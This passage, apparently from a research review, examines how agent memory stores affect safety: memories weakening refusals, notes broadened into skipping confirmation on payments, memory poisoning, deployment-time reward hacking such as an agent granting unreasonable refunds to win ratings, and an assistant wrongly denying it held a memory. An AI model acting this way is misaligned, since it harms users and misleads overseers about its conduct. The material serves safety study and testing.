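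Both papers are about hints in exam-style questions, which differ from memories in an agent's prompt. They also cover influences that a model doesn't mention, whereas an agent that explicitly rejects a note has mentioned it. Their results make it plausible that a rejected note can still influence an agent, but they don't show how often this happens.

Agents can also wrongly deny having a memory. A developer who runs an assistant with a searchable memory told it about a course she had completed and said she didn't know whether it already knew. The assistant replied that it hadn't known and had no memory of earlier conversations. Her logs showed that its prompt contained her sentence about the course from six days before, labeled as part of a past conversation. About twenty hours later, the same assistant discussed its retrieved memories without being asked.

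The developer found no other denial of this kind in 88 logged calls that included memories, though her search for typical phrases could have missed some. She could not determine the cause. The model may have overlooked text at the end of a long prompt, or it may not have treated inserted text as its own memory. Her message may also have prompted a stock phrase. She thought deliberate concealment was the least supported explanation. Because she did not rerun the call without the memory, this single case doesn't show whether the remembered sentence affected the reply.

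### Comparing what agents say with what they do

An experiment could test stated rejections by stopping an agent when it receives a note. The researchers would save everything in its context window, then generate many continuations from that point, some with the note, some without it and some with unrelated text of the same length as a control. They would record what the agent does next in each continuation and, when the note is included, whether the agent rejects it, accepts it or doesn't mention it.

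Comparing only the runs that reject the note with the runs that never received it would be a mistake. An agent that happens to notice the report already converts time zones is likely to reject the note and also to look elsewhere, so the rejecting runs would differ from the others even if the note had no effect.

One solution is to use situations where the agent almost always rejects the note. Suppose the agent opens the date function in 60 of 200 runs without the note and in 90 of 200 runs with it, a difference of 15 percentage points. Suppose it also rejects the note in 190 of the 200 runs with the note. The ten runs without a rejection can explain at most 5 of the 15 points, so at least 10 points would have to come from runs in which the agent said the note didn't apply. The 95% interval for the difference is about 6 to 24 points, so a real study would need more runs or more situations.

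A further test would keep the agent's sentence dismissing the note and generate new continuations from that point, some with the note still in the context window and some with it deleted. Any difference between the two sets would be an effect the note had despite being dismissed. Deleting the dismissal as well would show whether writing about time zones had itself drawn the agent's attention to dates. *Thought Branches* proposes similar resampling at different points in a model's reasoning to find where a hint begins to affect the answer.

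Tests should include correct, wrong and irrelevant notes, because an agent that rejects every note would look resistant to bad advice while losing the benefit of good advice. Some runs should also not ask the agent to comment on the note, since having to give an opinion may change what the agent does.

The lists of lessons that WikiTrace's agents produce would allow a simpler check. Researchers could delete the lessons an agent said it had not used and rerun the task several times. If the lists are accurate, the agent's actions should vary no more than they do between ordinary reruns, and deleting the lessons it said it had used should change its actions more.

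## Whether an agent's store tells you how it will behave

Someone might trust an agent that has a memory store because they have read the store and found nothing alarming, or because they tested the agent for safety before it had any memories. Experiments can check the premises behind both reasons.

### Trusting an agent because you can read its store

Suppose the owner of the online shop reads her coding agent's notes once a month and otherwise lets it work alone. Her confidence depends on three premises:

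- *Contents*: whatever the agent has learned since training is in the store.
- *Influence*: the stored text drives the agent's actions.
- *Interpretation*: she understands the text as the agent does.

If all three are true, she can predict how experience has changed the agent. She would still need to know how the model behaves without memory, since that comes from its weights.

An agent's notes largely contain what it has learned from earlier tasks, since running a model doesn't change its weights. But a lesson can also reach a later task through a skill or through training that changes the weights, and someone who reads only the notes would miss both. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026), a position paper, argues that deleting a memory should still work after a system has turned it into a skill or trained it into the weights.

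What an agent learned can also persist in its finished work. In one experiment by Liang and colleagues, agents repaired outdated tests for correct code and wrote notes on how to do it. They later applied the same repair to correct tests that had caught faulty code. In one case, the rewritten tests accepted a permission check that gave administrator rights to unknown users. Deleting the note would leave such a test in the project, where the agent would find it in the next session.

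A store also shows only its current state. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of AI companions, points out that users who can open a store don't see what the system discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry. For predicting behavior, losing a fact entirely matters less than losing the circumstances behind an entry that remains, because a fact that left no trace can't affect later sessions. For example, the entry "Don't ask before deleting" is hard to interpret if the store doesn't record what the agent was deleting at the time.

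### Which entries will matter

Only some entries in an agent's store influence what it does. Web agents often followed specific wrong advice, but altering condensed lessons often had little effect. The agent's owner can't tell from an entry's text alone whether it will influence the agent.

Someone reading an agent's store may also see entries that never reach the agent. *MemAudit* (2026) tests memory systems by trying to recover a simulated user's hidden preferences, once from the whole store and once through the system's own search. If a preference is in the store but the search doesn't return it, a person reading the store knows something about the user that the agent doesn't.

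Even the effect of a single entry can change as unrelated text accumulates around it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work on a user's computer. In each of 20 tests, the agent's memory contained a workflow note it had written itself, for example about running a health check, and following the note could expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers surrounded the note with up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer conversation. As this text grew, agents exposed credentials more often in all seven pairings of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem.

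The researchers suggest that a long memory weakens the model's attention to safety instructions, and that routine talk about configuration makes handling credentials seem normal. Adding the same amount of text about cooking instead would help separate these explanations. The individual rates are imprecise because there were only 20 tests. GPT-5.4 reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, or two tests and six if each test ran once. If the general pattern is right, though, an owner who correctly judged a note's effect in its first week might be wrong about it by the tenth.

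### How far a note reaches

To test the interpretation premise, it helps to separate three sets of situations, as Liang and colleagues do. H is the original interaction, m is the memory of it, and π is the agent:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{sc}(H)}_{\text{where the instruction applied}} \qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{sc}(m)}_{\text{what the memory's wording covers}} \qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{sc}_\pi(m)}_{\text{where the agent acts on it}}$$

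A reader of the store can work out the second set. Predicting the agent requires the third.

Liang and colleagues had agents carry out 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent usually wrote a note about this. In a new session, the researchers loaded the note and gave the agent one of 300 simulated high-stakes tasks, in coding or everyday life, that called for asking the user or running a check before acting. Without memory, Sonnet-4.6 and Opus-4.7 acted unsafely in under 1% of episodes. With their notes, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81% of episodes and Opus in 35 to 58%, depending on the kind of task.

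A careful reader of the notes could have foreseen some of this. One note read that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", which covers payments as well as old files. A judge compared 599 notes with the original instructions and rated 93% of the notes as broader.

However, wording explains only part of the effect. The researchers also gave the agents raw transcripts of the same chores. A transcript keeps the instruction in its original setting, so an agent that applies it to a payment has extended it. With transcripts, the two models still acted unsafely in 10 to 60% of episodes. The ratings of how broad the notes were also didn't consistently predict how often the agents acted unsafely. The transcript results are better evidence against reading notes to predict behavior than the ratings result, which is weak on its own because almost every note was too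 broad and the ratings varied little.

Some notes are also more dangerous than they look. Sonnet's notes from chores where the user had only asked it to prioritize speed generally did less harm than its notes waiving confirmation. But on coding tasks with an optional safety check, Sonnet acted unsafely in 72% of episodes with the speed notes and 66% with the notes waiving confirmation.

Accurate records can also mislead an agent when they are combined. In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' email cases, the memory system had summarized messages about two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither message.

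### Trusting an agent because it was safe at the start

Suppose the shop's owner instead tests the agent before it has any memories, and it refuses every dangerous request. She concludes that it will stay safe as the store fills. This conclusion also needs three premises:

- *Same model*: the weights that passed the test are still the ones in use.
- *Harmless records*: the agent does only ordinary work, so its store contains nothing dangerous.
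- *Stable refusals*: harmless memories don't change how the agent responds to a dangerous request.

The owner can check the first premise by confirming that nobody has changed the model. The second may fail without her knowledge, because an attacker can plant entries in the store that can steer later sessions. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers this risk. Two studies tested the premise about refusals, and it failed in both.

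Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that distills strategies from its past attempts. They ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B and had it work through SWE-bench Verified three times. They then asked it to write harmful programs from the RedCode-Gen benchmark, with and without the strategies in its context window. Without them, it refused 99.4% of requests and produced working harmful code for 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and produced working harmful code for 20.6%. For the other 25%, it did neither, so the drop in refusals overstates the increase in harm. This part of the study used one model and did not compare the strategies with other text of the same length.

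Their other experiments concern what the researchers call deployment-time reward hacking, in which an agent repeats whatever earned good ratings before, even when it no longer serves the user. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback followed by a new request. In one, a medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and advised them to breathe deeply. Seven models made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases on average, and none did so without the history. Because the researchers wrote the histories to contain a misleading pattern, the results measure how easily such histories mislead agents, but not how often they arise.

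### Experience from harmless tasks

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the premise about refusals more directly by letting agents collect their own experience. Seven models built workflows with AWM from either 812 ordinary WebArena tasks or 269 harmless household tasks in a simulator. The researchers then froze the store and gave the agents harmful requests from three benchmarks: 100 browser tasks (BrowserART), 657 web-related cases (Agent-SafetyBench) and 269 household hazards (SafeAgentBench). The table shows the percentage of tests in which GPT-4o, acting as judge, found the agent's behavior unsafe before and after the agent had the workflows.

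| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
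| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Some of these increases, such as Claude's six extra browser tasks, are small enough to be due to chance. But all 21 changes were increases, which would be very unlikely by chance alone.

The researchers also tested whether longer prompts were the cause. They removed ReasoningBank's lessons and had GPT-4o lengthen the system instructions by the same amount. The averages below, in percent, cover the five models in that test.

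| Benchmark | No experience | With lessons | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | 41.2 | 53.4 | 42.6 |
| SafeAgentBench | 23.3 | 29.9 | 22.7 |

Length alone had little effect, so the content of the lessons probably caused most of the increase. The control isn't entirely neutral, because the longer instructions added clarifications and constraints that may have made the agents more careful. Two models were safer with the longer instructions than with the original prompt.

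Annotators examined cases where adding harmless experience had turned an agent's safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the experience had supplied steps for the agent to carry out. Some steps, such as lighting a flame, were risky only in the new setting, while others were as ordinary as opening a container and putting something inside. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues argue that agents learn from the store how to finish tasks but not when to refuse them.

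In other cases (18 to 39% on SafeAgentBench and up to 17% on BrowserART), the experience had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Such an agent may have seemed safe before only because it couldn't carry out the request properly. An agent tested with an empty store can therefore seem cautious when it is only incompetent, and memory that makes it more competent removes the protection its incompetence gave.

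These results seem to conflict with an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, in which altering lessons had little effect on success. The results may differ because a lesson can be too general to help the agent complete a task but still make it more inclined to act than to refuse. The lessons' attention scores were low in the earlier paper but high for Qwen3-32B in this one, perhaps because the earlier prompts also contained raw trajectories.

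### How safety changes as the store grows

As the store grew in the household tests with ReasoningBank, unsafe behavior rose sharply within the first few checks and then stayed high. In a longer run of more than 800 steps on web tasks, Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe behavior on Agent-SafetyBench rose only slightly, from about 52% to just over 55%, but never returned to its starting level. Giving GPT-4o more lessons at a time also increased unsafe behavior.

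Shao and colleagues saw a more abrupt change. They simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it fell sharply. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with good ratings. Each of the ten test requests moves the rate by 10 points, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but the test at round 50 gave no warning of it.

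Simply counting violations over time can mislead, though. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on an Enron employee's mailbox from the period before the company's collapse. Violations accumulated with memory and without it, partly because the emails themselves became more sensitive. To remove this effect, the researchers saved copies of the store at different sizes and tested each copy on the same 40 requests, without letting the tests add anything to it. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the agent was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content could be traced to a retrieved item. (This count leaves out any violations that memory prevented.)

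In two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, the rate typically rose as the store grew. It reached roughly 30 to 50% for systems that searched widely through old material, but stayed around 10 to 20% for one that kept only recent text. Shuffling the order of past interactions left most of the increase in place, so the store's contents seem to matter more than their order. The researchers chose requests that at least one system had failed in a pilot, so these rates are much higher than an ordinary office would see.

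### Replies in defense of trust

The best reply is that memory rarely does visible harm in ordinary work. Xu and colleagues found only 16 harmful uses in 8,000 coding runs. But they were judging whether memory helped or harmed routine bug fixes, which is weak evidence about how agents handle dangerous requests. Both sets of results can be right. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests to an agent is dangerous. If memory raises the share that the agent carries out from 37% to 50%, as it did for GPT-4o on BrowserART, that adds 13 harmful actions per million requests. That risk might be acceptable for a shop but not for a bank with millions of customers.

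Another reply is that better instructions can reduce the problem. Shao and colleagues told agents that memories were "for reference only" and that they must decide independently. With this instruction, SE-Agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and its successful harmful programs fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the cases with misleading feedback, unsafe choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The instruction therefore reversed between a quarter and two fifths of memory's effect.

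Developers could also let the store record refusals. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the harmless experience. When the added experience included the agent's refusals, even alongside harmful tasks the agent had carried out, unsafe behavior rose much less. But the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often.

The choice of memory system also matters, although no design is clearly safest. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that harmless personal memories made chat agents more likely to comply with harmful requests in most categories. The effect was smallest with Mem0, which stores more abstract memories, and large with two systems that keep detailed episodes. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' office tests, by contrast, systems that retrieved summaries tended to cause more violations than those that retrieved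 exact text. The results may differ because the studies tested different kinds of harm. A summary can leave out the personal details that make a harmful request seem legitimate, but it can also merge facts about different people.

Finally, a program can check the retrieved text before the agent responds. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved items. It caught 97.0% of violations in the medical practice and 98.4% at the registrar's office. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were correct, were 0.692 and 0.573, so only about 54% and 40% of its alarms were correct. This many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the agent answer without memory, but not if a person has to review each one.

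### What each kind of trust requires

Each of these results concerns an agent with a particular store, so a safety test should cover the agent and its store together.

| Question | What it requires | Tested so far | Only inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the store change how the agent behaves? | Runs with and without the store | Yes, in simulations and on benchmarks | That the same effects occur at similar rates in real use |
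| Which entry is responsible? | Runs with entries removed or altered | For task success, and for safety when researchers replaced all the lessons at once | That removing one bad entry restores safety |
| Why did the agent act as it did last week? | A record of the text delivered at each step | Such records let researchers judge the use of memory and predict violations | That keeping them makes a deployed agent safer |
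| Is the agent still safe? | The same tests repeated as the store grows | Repeated tests have revealed gradual and sudden changes | How often to retest, and on how many tasks |

Records of which items the agent received are useful because the store may have changed since the session. *MemoSync* (2026), a tool for developers who work with coding agents, also assesses every delivered item after each turn. It uses a separate branch of the conversation to judge whether the agent violated the item, or whether the item shaped the agent's actions, didn't apply, or had no visible effect. The tool marks whether a verdict came from this review or from the agent's own citations. Confirming a verdict would require a rerun without the item, as with Xu and colleagues' verdicts.

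The number of test tasks matters too. If a new entry causes unsafe behavior on a share p of the test tasks, the chance that n independent tasks all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each task has a 5% chance of revealing a problem, a test of 20 tasks would miss it 36% of the time, and a test of 100 tasks would miss it 0.6% of the time. But if none of the tasks involves refunds, no number of them will reveal a bad lesson about refunds.

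This suggests that a readable store is better used to help choose tests. If the owner finds a new note about skipping confirmation, she can test the agent on payments and deletions where it should ask first. None of these studies compares tests chosen this way with a fixed set, so the advantage is only inferred. The owner would still need the fixed set, because harmless lessons about household chores also weakened refusals, and nothing in their text would have suggested testing for that.

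Retesting also makes sense after any maintenance that rewrites the store. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) mentions an agent that worked reliably for weeks but got worse after its memory was compacted, and reports that researchers rarely measure the effects of such events. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests a related risk over three rounds, storing each of the agent's answers as a new memory so that a flawed answer can influence the next round.

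Shao and colleagues recommend keeping versions of the agent's state so that developers can return to one that passed if a later retest fails, but they did not test this. Restoring an old store discards every useful lesson saved since that version. Deleting only the faulty entry avoids that loss, but the error may return in new lessons written from runs that the entry influenced. Chen, Feng and colleagues found little evidence on repairing the entries that a bad one has produced, or on whether agents stay safe once they start learning again.
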